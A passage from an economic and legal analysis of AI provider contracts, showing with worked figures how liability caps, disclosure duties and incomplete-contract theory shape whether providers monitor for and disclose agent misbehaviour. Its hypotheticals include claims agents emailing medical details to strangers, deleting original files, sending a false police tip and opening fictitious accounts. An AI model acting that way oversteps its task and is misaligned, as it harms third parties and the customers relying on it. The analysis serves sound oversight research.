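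Suppose the agent was working for a US federal agency under the GSA clause. The break-in involved the garage's data, not the government's, so it may not be a material violation. If a recent update had loosened the model's behavioural constraints, the contractor would have seven days to report that change to the agency. A European city using the full model clauses could expect its supplier to report the fault, with or without an update. Neither buyer would have to tell the garage, which might have to find the break-in from its own server logs.

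## Whether these terms reward looking for misbehaviour

A company that cares only about money will look for faults in an AI system if it expects the search to save it more than the search costs. The search might prevent millions of dollars of harm to other people, but a provider whose contracts make it pay for little of that harm may have no financial reason to look.

The $600,000 contract from the last section shows how large the gap might be. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance each year of developing a serious fault. If nobody catches the fault early, the customer loses $4 million and an outsider loses $2 million, as before. Early detection cuts these losses to $600,000 and $400,000. Monitoring costs $200,000 a year. Without monitoring, the customer traces the fault to the provider only 30% of the time.

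Suppose also that all the customer's losses are direct, that the provider is liable for them up to its $600,000 cap, and that nobody compensates the outsider. The numbers are invented, so the totals matter less than how they change with the contract terms.

### Who gains from early detection

Monitoring reduces the expected harm from $600,000 a year (10% of $6 million) to $100,000 (10% of $1 million). Early detection is therefore worth $500,000 a year to everyone combined, two and a half times what it costs.

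Most of that goes to the customer. If nobody looks and a fault occurs, the customer loses $4 million and has a 30% chance of recovering $600,000, for an average loss of $3.82 million. A fault has a 10% chance of occurring each year, so the expected loss is $382,000 a year. If the provider finds the fault early and discloses it, the customer loses only $600,000 and can recover all of it, so detection is worth the full $382,000 a year to the customer.

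The provider's position is the reverse. If it never looks, it expects to pay 10% × 30% × $600,000, or $18,000 a year. If it looks and discloses what it finds, it expects to pay 10% × $600,000, or $60,000, because the customer no longer has to work out who was at fault. Looking therefore adds $42,000 to the provider's expected liability, on top of the $200,000 for monitoring.

This odd result comes from the cap. The provider owes $600,000 whether the customer lost $4 million or $600,000, so catching the fault early makes the provider more likely to have to pay without reducing the amount it owes.

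| What the provider does | Provider expects to pay | Customer expects to lose | Outsider expects to lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | $18,000 | $382,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Looks, fixes and discloses | $60,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Looks and fixes quietly | $18,000 | $42,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The table leaves out the $200,000 cost of monitoring. It also assumes, as before, that the customer can prove a breach of contract once it knows about the fault. If the customer could never prove a breach, the provider would expect to pay nothing in any row. The provider would then risk less by disclosing the fault, but would still have no reason to spend $200,000 on monitoring.

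Changing who pays the outsider makes little difference to the provider. If the outsider could recover everything from the customer, early detection would be worth $542,000 to the customer, and the provider's figures would stay the same.

The terms reward the customer for looking, since $382,000 is well above $200,000. This incentive is useful for checking what an agent did with a particular claim. But a customer working alone often can't find a rare fault, however much it spends.

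In principle, the customer could pay the provider to look for faults. The provider would need at least $242,000 a year to cover monitoring and the extra liability, and the customer would gain up to $382,000, leaving $140,000 for them to divide. But if the provider reported nothing, the customer couldn't tell whether it had found no faults, kept one to itself or hardly looked. The bargain also leaves out the outsider. If monitoring cost $400,000, it would still be worth buying when everyone's savings were counted, but the two companies wouldn't buy it because together they would save only $340,000.

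### The quiet fix

A provider that finds a fault can correct it in the next model update without disclosing it. In the table, this costs $42,000 less than disclosure, and the outsider is no worse off. The customer is $340,000 better off than if nobody had looked for the fault, though it usually bears its remaining loss.

So a quiet fix is far better than no fix, and a rule that discouraged it without replacing it could do harm. But the table makes a quiet fix look better than it is, because it leaves out any damage that silence adds. When the agent deletes original claims instead of duplicates, retraining the model stops further deletions, but an insurer that hasn't heard about the problem may not restore the missing files before its backups expire. Similarly, nobody will ask a stranger to delete the motorist's medical details if nobody knows that the stranger has them.

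A provider that stays silent also risks being found out. Suppose that every customer who traced a quietly fixed fault also learned that the provider had known about it. Disclosure would then be cheaper if being found out cost the provider more than $1.4 million in lost business or legal costs, since 10% × 30% × $1.4 million is $42,000. A large provider might well fear a loss of that size.

### Reputation and shared monitoring

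A provider might also look for faults to protect its reputation. Suppose customers forgave every fault that a provider disclosed but punished it for any fault they had to trace themselves. Looking and disclosing would then be profitable only if each traced fault cost the provider about $8.1 million in profit. That is more than 13 years of this customer's fees, so the fear of losing one customer wouldn't be enough, though the fear of a scandal that drove away hundreds could be.

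A provider can also use the same monitoring system across contracts. With 100 identical customers, the same $200,000 system would cost $2,000 per customer and prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. Yet under these terms the provider still wouldn't save anything on liability. Disclosure would add $4.2 million to what it expects to pay its customers, and that total would rise with the number of customers even as the monitoring cost per customer fell.

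Without the cap, the provider would expect to pay each customer $120,000 a year if it never monitored for misbehaviour and $60,000 if it monitored and disclosed what it found. With four customers, the savings would cover the cost of monitoring. But fixing problems without disclosing them would cost the provider only $18,000 per customer, so removing the cap would encourage it to monitor but not to disclose.

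### When liability makes companies learn about risks

Economists have studied the decision to look for a risk separately from the decision to disclose it. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered a company that doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous but can pay a fixed cost to find out, for example by running more laboratory tests. According to the summary in *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015), strict liability, which applies even to a careful company, gives the company the right incentive both to find out and to take care.

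In the $600,000 contract, if the provider had to pay for all the harm and every fault could be traced to it, it would expect to pay $600,000 a year without looking for faults and $100,000 with early detection. Early detection would then save it $500,000, the same as the total benefit to everyone. The actual terms meet neither condition, because the cap limits what the provider pays and most faults are never traced to it.

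Under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless, the incentive to look for misbehaviour depends on how a court treats ignorance. If the court judges the company's precautions by what it ought to have found out, the company has the right incentive to look. If the court judges them only by what the company actually knew, the incentive is wrong, and the company may do better by not knowing. This resembles the difference in the indemnity exclusions between what a customer knew and what it should have known. "Should have known" is the better wording for encouraging companies to look, provided that an arbitrator is willing to hold that a reasonable company would have tested.

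Goeschl and Pfrommer added an argument against relying on strict liability for new technology. Some risks show up only when many people use a product, however much testing comes first. They cite a study claiming that more than half of the drugs approved by the US regulator had serious side effects that trials had missed. If strict liability keeps early users away, nobody gets the experience needed to discover these risks. In their two-period calculation, a carefully designed negligence rule can do better because it lets the people with the most to gain use the technology first.

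A fault that appears once in 20,000 claims fits this description well, and a provider facing unlimited liability might refuse to sell agents to insurers. But Goeschl and Pfrommer assume that experience is public, so victims, scientists and regulators learn from an accident. When the only record of an accident is an email in one insurer's mailbox, and any dispute goes to private arbitration, widespread use produces much less public knowledge. Their argument supports protecting early users from some liability in exchange for information, but the present contracts provide this protection without requiring the information.

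Insurance can also weaken the incentive to look. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, studied companies that dislike risk and can learn for free whether their activity is dangerous. A company that learns can choose better precautions, but it may discover that it is a bad risk and has to pay more for cover and precautions. A company that stays ignorant can insure at the average price. They found that even free information can therefore leave a company worse off.

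If an insurer paid all the uncompensated losses of the customer in the example, most of the $382,000 saving would go to the insurer unless the premium rewarded monitoring. Insurance rarely removes the incentive to monitor altogether, because a company that makes claims one year tends to pay a higher premium the next. Still, Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had to pay liability out of their own pockets.

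### Why a company may avoid policing itself

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) showed that even uncapped liability can discourage a company from looking for misconduct. The paper considers employees who break the law on purpose, such as brokers who defraud clients. In its example, a firm that doesn't monitor its staff has five wrongdoers, each with a one-in-five chance of being detected. Monitoring deters two of them but raises the chance of detecting each of the other three to one in two.

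If F is the fine for each wrong, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F, without monitoring. With monitoring, it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. The firm will therefore never monitor, and a larger fine would make monitoring even less attractive.

Arlen and Kraakman describe two opposing effects. A "deterrent effect" lowers the firm's liability because fewer wrongs occur, and a "liability enhancement effect" raises it because more of the remaining wrongs come to light. Under the $600,000 contract, the provider saves nothing through earlier detection because of the cap, so only the enhancement effect remains. If the provider instead owed everyone in full, it would expect to pay $180,000 without looking and $100,000 with disclosure, a saving of $80,000, which is less than a sixth of what detection is worth to everyone.

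A broker who knows that the firm records his calls may decide not to lie to clients, whereas monitoring an AI agent mainly helps by letting people stop and retrain it. That difference changes how much harm monitoring prevents, but the provider still creates evidence against itself by monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman also thought that their main conclusions held for unintentional wrongs where strict liability applies.

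They proposed making part of a company's liability depend on whether it had monitored, investigated and reported properly. A company that did these things would still pay for the harm, so that it didn't expand a dangerous business too far, but one that neglected them would pay much more. This requires a court to know what good monitoring looks like. There may be an accepted standard for a bank's recorded phone lines but none yet for AI misbehaviour, because monitoring for it is much newer.

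A duty to monitor would also achieve little if the ordinary cap applied and customers could enforce the duty only after a fault. Even if meeting it freed the provider from all liability, the provider would save only $18,000 a year by spending $200,000, so the duty would need a consequence separate from that liability.

### Whether a duty to disclose would backfire

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) found that a company has less reason to look for dangers when it must disclose any it discovers.

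In the main analysis, companies aren't liable for harm, so buyers bear it. Each company can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers become suspicious of silence, but they can't assume that every silent company found bad results, because some never investigated.

A simple case shows how the hiding works. Suppose a product's expected harm is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and half of all companies have looked. Let x be the harm that buyers expect from a silent company and q the share of silent companies that never looked. In equilibrium:

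x = q × $50 + (1 − q) × (average harm among products worse than x)

The solution is about $59, with q about 71%. A company that finds harm below $59 gains by publishing it, while one that finds $90 is better off hiding among the companies that don't know. (Polinsky and Shavell also work out how many companies choose to look, which is fixed at half here to keep the arithmetic short.)

If disclosure is compulsory, a company can't hide a bad result, so searching is worth less to it and fewer companies search. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure is better when the extra searching produces enough good results to outweigh the hidden bad ones and the cost of the searches.

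The $600,000 contract can produce the same effect. Suppose monitoring also protected the provider's reputation, a benefit worth $220,000 a year to it. If the provider could fix faults without disclosing them, it would monitor, because the benefit exceeds the $200,000 cost. If it had to disclose every fault, the extra liability would raise the cost to $242,000, so it would stop monitoring and leave customers with an undetected fault.

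This is a valid objection to a disclosure duty on its own, but it applies only to providers for which the decision to monitor is close. The choice of rule would not affect a provider that gained $1 million in reputation from monitoring, which would monitor anyway, or one that gained $50,000, which would not. Polinsky and Shavell themselves noted that if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies investigate, it should also make them disclose. A duty to disclose is therefore much safer when combined with a duty to monitor, though regulators and customers are unlikely to know exactly how much monitoring is right.

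In that analysis, the conflict disappears if companies are strictly liable and compensate buyers in full. Buyers then don't care about the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. If buyers can also take precautions, and lose some compensation when they don't, the company wants to publish even bad news, because careful buyers reduce the compensation it owes. An AI provider's customer can take precautions, such as requiring a clerk to approve every email, but the provider pays for too little of the harm to benefit much from them.

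Voluntary disclosure is less reliable under AI contracts than in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, for two reasons. In their analysis, the people harmed are the buyers, who can refuse to buy. The motorist buys nothing, so the provider's sales may not reflect the motorist's risk. The buyers in their analysis also know that a danger might exist. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) found that a company is less likely to disclose when more of its customers are unaware that the product could have bad effects. An insurer that has never considered whether its software might send emails on its own won't find the provider's silence suspicious.

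Li and colleagues also found that companies disclose more when they can aim the information at customers who are already aware. A provider might confidentially tell a bank's security team about a fault without telling smaller customers.

### Paying less for coming forward

Another way to encourage disclosure is to reduce the penalty for those who report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses this for public enforcement, such as environmental regulation. Officials save money because they don't have to catch people who come forward. People who report also face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

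For this to work, reporting a fault mustn't cost a provider more than staying silent. In the example, a provider that stays silent after a fault expects to pay 30% of $600,000, or $180,000, while one that discloses it pays the full $600,000, more than three times as much. The contract should charge a provider that discloses no more than $180,000.

Contracts can't simply copy the idea, because a fine goes to the government while damages go to the victim. If disclosure cut the provider's damages to $180,000, the customer would bear another $420,000 of its own loss. The customer might accept this in return for hearing about the fault in time, since it would still lose far less than $4 million.

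Kaplow and Shavell's analysis also assumes that people know what they have done. A provider has to look for misbehaviour first, and the discount wouldn't cover the cost. It would expect to pay $18,000 a year whether it disclosed, stayed silent or never looked, and monitoring would still cost $200,000.

### Work that nobody measures

Even a provider that wants to find faults has to decide how its engineers spend their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for instance, they may drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

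In their mathematical version, a worker divides effort among tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. When the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a larger bonus for one draws effort away from the others. The harder it is to measure the neglected task, the weaker the bonus for the measured one should be. In some cases, the best contract pays only a fixed wage.

AI contracts attach consequences to things that are relatively easy to check, such as whether Anthropic reported a data breach within 48 hours or whether a Microsoft customer had switched on the right copyright filter. Nobody counts the faults that a provider could have found but didn't. The same thing can happen inside the insurer, where a clerk who is supposed to read every email the agent drafts will probably start to skim them if their bonus depends on how many claims they close each day.

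The theory's prediction depends on whether the tasks compete. If one system can detect both stolen accounts and misbehaving agents, spending more on security may also improve the search for misbehaviour. OpenAI, however, runs separate monitors for misuse and misalignment, so at least some of the work is separate. In such cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom advise giving hard-to-measure and easy-to-measure tasks to different people. A provider could do this by assigning the search for misbehaviour to a team whose pay doesn't depend on sales or release dates.

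### Evidence from other industries

Data breaches are the closest comparison for which there are numbers. American states adopted laws at different times requiring companies to tell people about breaches, so researchers could compare identity theft before and after each law. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used reports made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

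That is a modest benefit, and the data are imperfect because many victims never complain to the Commission. A breach notice could also prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored, which would hide part of the improvement. The study doesn't show whether companies started looking less carefully for breaches, which is Polinsky and Shavell's concern. The comparison with AI is also weaker where a notice is of little use to its recipient. Someone whose bank details leak can watch the account, but the motorist can do little once a stranger has learned of a diagnosis.

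Aviation, by contrast, protects the person who reports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried collecting reports of mistakes itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System has been run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names from the reports and sends warnings to people who can correct the problem. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, though not for a crime or an accident.

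The system has received more than two million reports, which shows that protecting reporters and giving them a neutral recipient can produce a lot of information. It is much harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because it covers the whole country and there is no similar group of pilots outside it to compare. NASA also warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, since reporting is voluntary. Pilots usually know when they have made a mistake, so the system is better evidence of how to get a clerk to report an odd email than of how to get a provider to search millions of transcripts.

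Hospitals provide some evidence on whether admitting a fault increases what an organisation has to pay. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was to blame. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, Kachalia, Kaufman, Boothman and colleagues (2010) found that after the programme began, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits or other encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75.

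If AI customers reacted like these patients, the $42,000 penalty for disclosure might be too high. However, the study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during its later part. Patients also often know already that something went wrong, so honesty may calm people who would have sued anyway. But an insurer that blames a clerk for the agent's email isn't thinking of suing the provider, so disclosure could create a claim that wouldn't otherwise exist.

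Experience with corporate crime is less encouraging. American prosecutors have long offered lighter treatment to companies that report their own offences, and Arlen (2022) credits this policy and broad corporate liability with enabling the United States to reach more criminal settlements with large companies than any other country. Coffee (2022) argues that companies still rarely report themselves and can easily absorb the penalties. Both could be right, since prosecutors can also settle with companies they caught themselves. Coffee's point fits the $600,000 contract, because a discount means little to a company that doesn't expect to pay much.

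### Why providers publish incidents anyway

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic looked for faults and disclosed ones they found, although no customer contract required them to. This contradicts a simple prediction from the calculation, which is that providers won't look for faults or disclose any they find by chance.

Several motives could explain it. Both companies sell to businesses that worry about agents, and describing a small failure in detail may reassure those buyers more than silence. Staff who study misbehaviour want to publish their work, and many of them joined these companies because they care about safety. Laws on reporting serious incidents also give providers a reason to build systems to detect them.

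But most of the published incidents involved no customer who could claim under a contract, and the harm was usually small. Providers have least to lose by disclosing such incidents, so the calculation would predict more openness about them than about an expensive fault in customers' own systems. The providers' record is evidence against a crude version of the theory, in which companies respond only to liability. It doesn't show that they would be equally open when a letter to 500 insurers might produce 500 claims.

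OpenAI's misalignment monitor is harder to reconcile with the calculation. It alerts customers to what their own agents have done, and customers could use the alerts as evidence against OpenAI. OpenAI built it anyway, presumably because a safer agent is easier to sell or because its staff thought it was right. With so many customers, the cost of monitoring each one may also be low.

An alert, though, concerns a single conversation. The vendor can learn from it that its own agent may have sent data to the wrong place, but not whether the same model has done so at 50 other companies. OpenAI could report such a pattern without naming anyone. The incidents published so far don't show whether it would do so for a fault that had already cost its customers millions.

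## What the parties cannot write down in advance

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard contracts have detailed rules on stolen accounts, publicity and arbitration, but they barely deal with a model that does something nobody asked for. Providers may have written so little about this because a duty to report misbehaviour could cost them money. They may also have found such behaviour hard to describe.

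Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what happens in some situations that matter to the parties. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) lists three reasons for this: the parties may not foresee an event, describing it may cost too much, or a court may be unable to establish the facts. All three problems can arise with an AI agent.

### Why misbehaviour is hard to define

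Some events don't occur to anyone beforehand. Before July 2026, a lawyer could have spent weeks listing the risks of having Claude invent example tasks for random webpages without thinking of a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. An insurer's AI claims agent might do something equally odd, such as opening a fictitious customer account at a garage to see its repair prices.

Other events are easy to foresee but would take too long to describe. For example, a claims agent might send an email it shouldn't. If it can write to 10 kinds of recipient about 20 types of claim, at 8 stages of a claim, with 5 categories of information, there are 8,000 combinations, and for many of them the right answer would still depend on the details of the claim. A general phrase avoids this drafting, as when OpenAI requires oversight "appropriate to the task", but the parties will have to settle what was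 appropriate if they later disagree.

Sometimes both parties know what happened but can't prove it to an arbitrator. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. Suppose a clerk told the agent to "deal with this file" and it rejected the claim. After years of working with the model, engineers at the vendor and the provider might agree that the agent went well beyond a normal reading of the instruction, but an arbitrator would see a vague instruction and a plausible response.

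Better records help with this last problem. A log of the instruction, the agent's permissions and each action can let the engineers prove what only they know, but it would not have helped anyone foresee the murder tip.

### Who decides when the contract is silent

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't mention. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. They call this right to decide what the contract leaves open a residual right of control, and they treat ownership as having that right.

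*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership more narrowly, as the power to exclude others from an asset. This describes a hosted AI model well, because the provider can switch off a customer's access. With an open-weight model, the customer runs its own copy, which the developer can't alter or remove remotely, so the developer would have to enforce its licence in court.

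In both papers, the parties can negotiate once the unexpected happens, and they always reach a sensible deal. The publisher gets its extra copies, but the printer can charge more for them by threatening to refuse, so control affects how the two divide the gain. A company that expects to lose part of the return on an investment this way may invest too little or not at all, a problem economists call hold-up.

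Hart and Moore give the example of a chef who could spend 100 learning a cuisine. The skill would be worth 240 to one tycoon who entertains on a yacht, and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. Splitting the 240 equally among the three gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef and the tycoon split the 240 between them. The chef then gets 120, which is enough to make learning the cuisine worthwhile.

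### A vendor that could build test tools

Suppose the claims-software vendor could spend $100,000 on tools that replay old claims through a model and check every email, payment and deletion that the agent attempts. The tools would prevent $160,000 of losses but would work with only one provider's model, because they depend on that model's interface and weaknesses.

The tools are worth building, since they would save $60,000 more than they cost. But once the vendor has built them, the provider could raise its prices or withdraw a feature that the tools need. If the two then bargained and split the $160,000 in savings equally, the vendor would get $80,000. That is $20,000 less than the tools cost, so a vendor that expects this outcome won't build them.

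The result changes if the vendor can use the tools elsewhere. In the standard calculation, which John Moore explains in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, each side first gets what it could earn without a deal, and the two split the rest equally. If the tools were worth $60,000 with another provider's model, the vendor would get that $60,000 plus half of the remaining $100,000, for a total of $110,000, which would justify the cost.

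But Moore also warns that the theory's predictions depend on how people bargain. In another common model, an outside offer matters only if it beats what the vendor would get by staying. The threat to leave for $60,000 then has no effect, because the vendor already expects $80,000 from staying.

| Value of the tools with another provider | Vendor's profit if the two split what is left | Vendor's profit if only a better offer counts |
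|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| $60,000 | $10,000 | −$20,000 |
| $120,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Hold-up more often leads to too little testing than to none. Suppose the vendor can buy tests in batches that cost $20,000 each. The first batch prevents $100,000 of losses, the second $50,000 and the third $30,000. All three are worth buying, but a vendor that keeps only half the benefit will stop after the second, and the batch it skips may well be the one that tests for rare faults.

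In reality, a provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to haggle over tools it has never heard of. It is more likely to break them by updating the model for its own reasons. If there is an even chance of this happening before the tools have prevented any losses, their expected value to the vendor is again $80,000. The provider may never find out that it discouraged the testing.

A veto over updates would protect the vendor's investment, but Grossman and Hart show that giving one side more control weakens the other side's reason to invest. If each of 500 insurers could block a retrained model until the provider paid it to consent, the provider would have less reason to work on safety fixes. Grossman and Hart's theory favours giving control to the party whose investment matters more, which for retraining a model is plainly the provider.

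That argument doesn't apply to every decision about the model. Grossman and Hart note in passing that the right to audit may be a residual right. If a contract doesn't mention inspections, the company that hosts the model decides who may inspect it. Letting an insurer inspect test results would interfere much less with the provider's work than letting it block an update.

The theory also fits less well with the compromise that ended the 2026 dispute over data retention, in which the customer holds the logs and the provider runs the detection. Hart and Moore argue that assets that are useless without each other should have one owner, because separate owners would each need the other's agreement to use them. Their model doesn't include professional secrecy, the main reason customers wanted to hold the logs.

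### The decisions that providers keep

The table sets out who controls some important decisions under the standard terms. The OpenAI entries come from its May 2025 agreement.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the terms | Anthropic, on 30 days' notice | OpenAI; most changes don't affect order forms already signed |
| Changing published prices | Anthropic, after 30 days at most | OpenAI, after 14 days |
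| Updating or withdrawing a model | Anthropic; the terms set no specific limit | OpenAI; the customer may leave if functionality falls materially |
| Suspending access | Anthropic, on a reasonable belief that there are grounds | OpenAI, for a breach, a legal requirement or a "Security Emergency" |
| Ending the contract when nobody is at fault | Either side; Anthropic must give 30 days' notice | Neither side has a general right |

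When OpenAI changes its terms in ways it doesn't consider material, the changes take effect the day it posts them on its website. Even a customer with a signed order form accepts new terms for a later feature by using that feature.

Anthropic can suspend service for reasons other than safety, including a material increase in the cost of serving the customer or a decision by one of its suppliers to cut Anthropic off. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes, including lost data. If a supplier's dispute with Anthropic stopped an insurer's AI claims agent from working for a week, the insurer would have to bear the cost.

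The power to suspend also lets providers interpret their usage policies first. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes broke the policy, without having to prove a breach. OpenAI's terms require an actual violation, but OpenAI can still act before anyone else has ruled on whether one occurred. An Anthropic customer could ask a court for an urgent order restoring access, but OpenAI's exceptions to arbitration don't clearly allow its customers to do so.

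OpenAI defines a Security Emergency as use of its services that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement of someone's rights, or liability. An agent that emails medical details to strangers would probably qualify, so the insurer could lose access while it was still investigating. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to keep such a suspension narrow and to restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem.

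Who gets to interpret a contract can matter even when the ambiguity is small. Under Anthropic's terms, new prices take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them "or Customer otherwise receives Notice", whichever is earlier. This could mean that a price rise takes effect as soon as the customer is notified by email, or that the customer has 30 days either way. Courts often interpret such ambiguities against the company that wrote the contract, but under Anthropic's terms neither party counts as the drafter.

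California law puts some limits on these powers through the duty of good faith, which courts read into every contract and apply to a party that has discretion over the other's rights. Courts are reluctant to use the duty to override a power that the contract expressly grants, so it would help most against a provider that acted for a dishonest reason.

Hart and Moore point out that control over an asset often comes with a claim on its profit, but doesn't have to. Under these contracts, the provider controls how the model behaves, while the customer bears most of the losses when it behaves badly. It makes more sense to criticize this separation of control from losses than the provider's control itself, because somebody has to decide when to update a model.

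### What the power to leave is worth

Customers can respond to a bad decision by switching providers. Anthropic's customers can end their contracts at any time by giving notice. But customers who switch can lose whatever they have invested in the model, including tests, prompts and staff training.

OpenAI says customers who disagree with new terms may stop using the services or terminate under section 11. But section 11 allows termination only if the other side becomes insolvent, closes down or fails to remedy a material breach. A customer that pays as it goes can stop at any time, but one that has committed to a minimum spend still has to pay it. If a customer committed to $600,000 and left after spending $200,000, it could owe the other $400,000 immediately.

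There is an exception if the customer ends the agreement "for cause", but OpenAI doesn't define the term. An uncured breach should qualify, but an update that removed a feature might not, even though the agreement specifically lets the customer leave for that reason. A customer that signs a large order would do well to define the term in the order form.

In exchange for the commitment, a signed order protects the customer from most changes to the terms. Anthropic's standard customers can leave easily but have little protection against such changes. The vendor in the example would probably prefer OpenAI's approach if it planned to build expensive test tools and the order also required the relevant model to remain available.

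The threat to leave works only against changes that customers notice. Customers resisted Anthropic's retention rule in 2026 because they knew about it before they could use the new models. But if an update doubled the rate of unrequested emails to one per 10,000 claims, an insurer that handles 2,000 claims a month would see one about every five months instead of every ten. The insurer would need years of data to be confident that the rate had changed.

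### Whether contracts have to be incomplete

Maskin and Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that rational parties may not need to describe future events in advance. If they can forecast how much each possible outcome would be worth to them and how likely it is, they can write the contract in terms of those amounts and fill in the events later. California's SB 53 similarly defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion.

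The parties still have to report the amounts honestly when no court can check them. Maskin describes a way to achieve this by letting each side challenge the other's figures. Suppose a vendor buys monitoring from its provider, at a price that rises with the value the vendor reports. The monitoring is worth $90,000 to the vendor, but it reports $50,000 to get a lower price. The procedure would work like this:

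1. The provider challenges the figure, and the vendor pays it a fine.
2. The provider offers the vendor a choice between monitoring for $70,000 and no monitoring at no charge.
3. A vendor that really valued monitoring at $50,000 would refuse to pay $70,000. This vendor accepts, because it still gains $20,000, and so reveals that it lied.
4. If the vendor had refused, the provider would have had to pay a fine twice as large for making a false accusation.

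A vendor that expects this will tell the truth from the start. The same procedure makes the provider report its costs honestly. The contract can set the price at the reported value plus the reported cost, adjusted by a fixed amount so that both sides still want the deal. The provider keeps every extra dollar of value it creates, and the vendor keeps every dollar it saves the provider in costs. Neither has to fear hold-up, even though nobody described the monitoring in advance.

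The fine for a false accusation is the weak point. It must go to an outsider, because a vendor that received it would have a reason to make even a justified challenge fail. But just before paying an outsider, the two companies would both do better by cancelling that part of the contract and sharing the money. If they expect to do this, the fine loses its effect.

Hart and Moore developed this reply in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999). According to Maskin, when their model includes enough possible situations, such a procedure is no better than having no contract.

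Maskin proposes replacing the fine with a coin toss in which the accuser wins or loses a large sum. The other side gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to sabotage a fair challenge, while an accuser that dislikes risk will avoid making a false one. This could work between two small companies, but a gamble that could bankrupt a customer would hardly matter to a provider with billions of dollars in revenue.

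The need to forecast is an even bigger problem with AI agents. Maskin concedes that forecasting may be "too much to expect" of real people. Tirole (1999) identifies a tension in the opposing theory, which assumes that people are rational enough to calculate the consequences of a contract but can't describe the events it covers. Neither assumption fits an insurer that has never considered that its software might send emails on its own. Even a perfect contract of this kind would reflect only the two companies' gains and losses, so it could ignore the motorist.

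A textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku observes that nobody sees such procedures in the real economy. Maskin replies that auctions and options often use similar logic, but he calls it an unsolved question why the market hasn't produced something closer to his design. Moore acknowledges that economists still have no watertight theory of why contracts are incomplete.

The useful lesson of this debate for AI contracts is that a missing clause on misbehaviour doesn't prove that nobody could have written one. The GSA, for example, wrote a duty to report weaker guardrails within seven days. A provider that calls a duty impossible to define should have to explain which obstacle prevents it.

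### Grievances and repeat business

In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore proposed instead that people use the contract to judge what they are entitled to. If a contract leaves the price open, for example, the seller may expect the top of the range and the buyer the bottom, and at least one of them will be disappointed. According to Yuhikaku's supplement, a seller who feels cheated may deliver poorer quality than it could. A fixed price can therefore be better than a flexible one, even when circumstances change.

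Safety feedback is easy to withhold in this way because customers give it voluntarily. A bank that believes its provider has gone back on a negotiated promise can stop reporting faults without breaching the contract, and the provider might not notice. Hart found the predicted behaviour in laboratory games, but these are weak evidence of how a bank's lawyers and engineers would react to a change of terms.

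Companies also keep promises that no court would enforce, because they want to go on doing business together. Economists call such an arrangement a relational contract. A provider might informally promise to warn a customer about faults, and keep the promise because the customer would leave if it found out that the provider had failed to warn it.

How well this works depends on the value of the future business. In the $600,000 contract, staying silent is cheaper unless being found out would cost the provider more than $1.4 million. Suppose the only cost is losing this customer. If the provider makes $180,000 a year from the customer and discounts future profit at 10% a year, the two would have to expect to work together for about another 16 years for the loss to reach $1.4 million.

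Few companies can expect that in a market where models change every few months. The promise becomes more believable if customers talk to one another, because a provider that breaks it then risks losing many of them at once. Confidentiality and private arbitration make it harder for customers to share what happened to them.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield applied these ideas to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compared a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Designers can't put everything they care about into the formula, just as companies can't list every event in a contract. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) makes the same comparison and says that a designer's ideal would be a complete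 contract covering every situation, but that this is rarely if ever possible.

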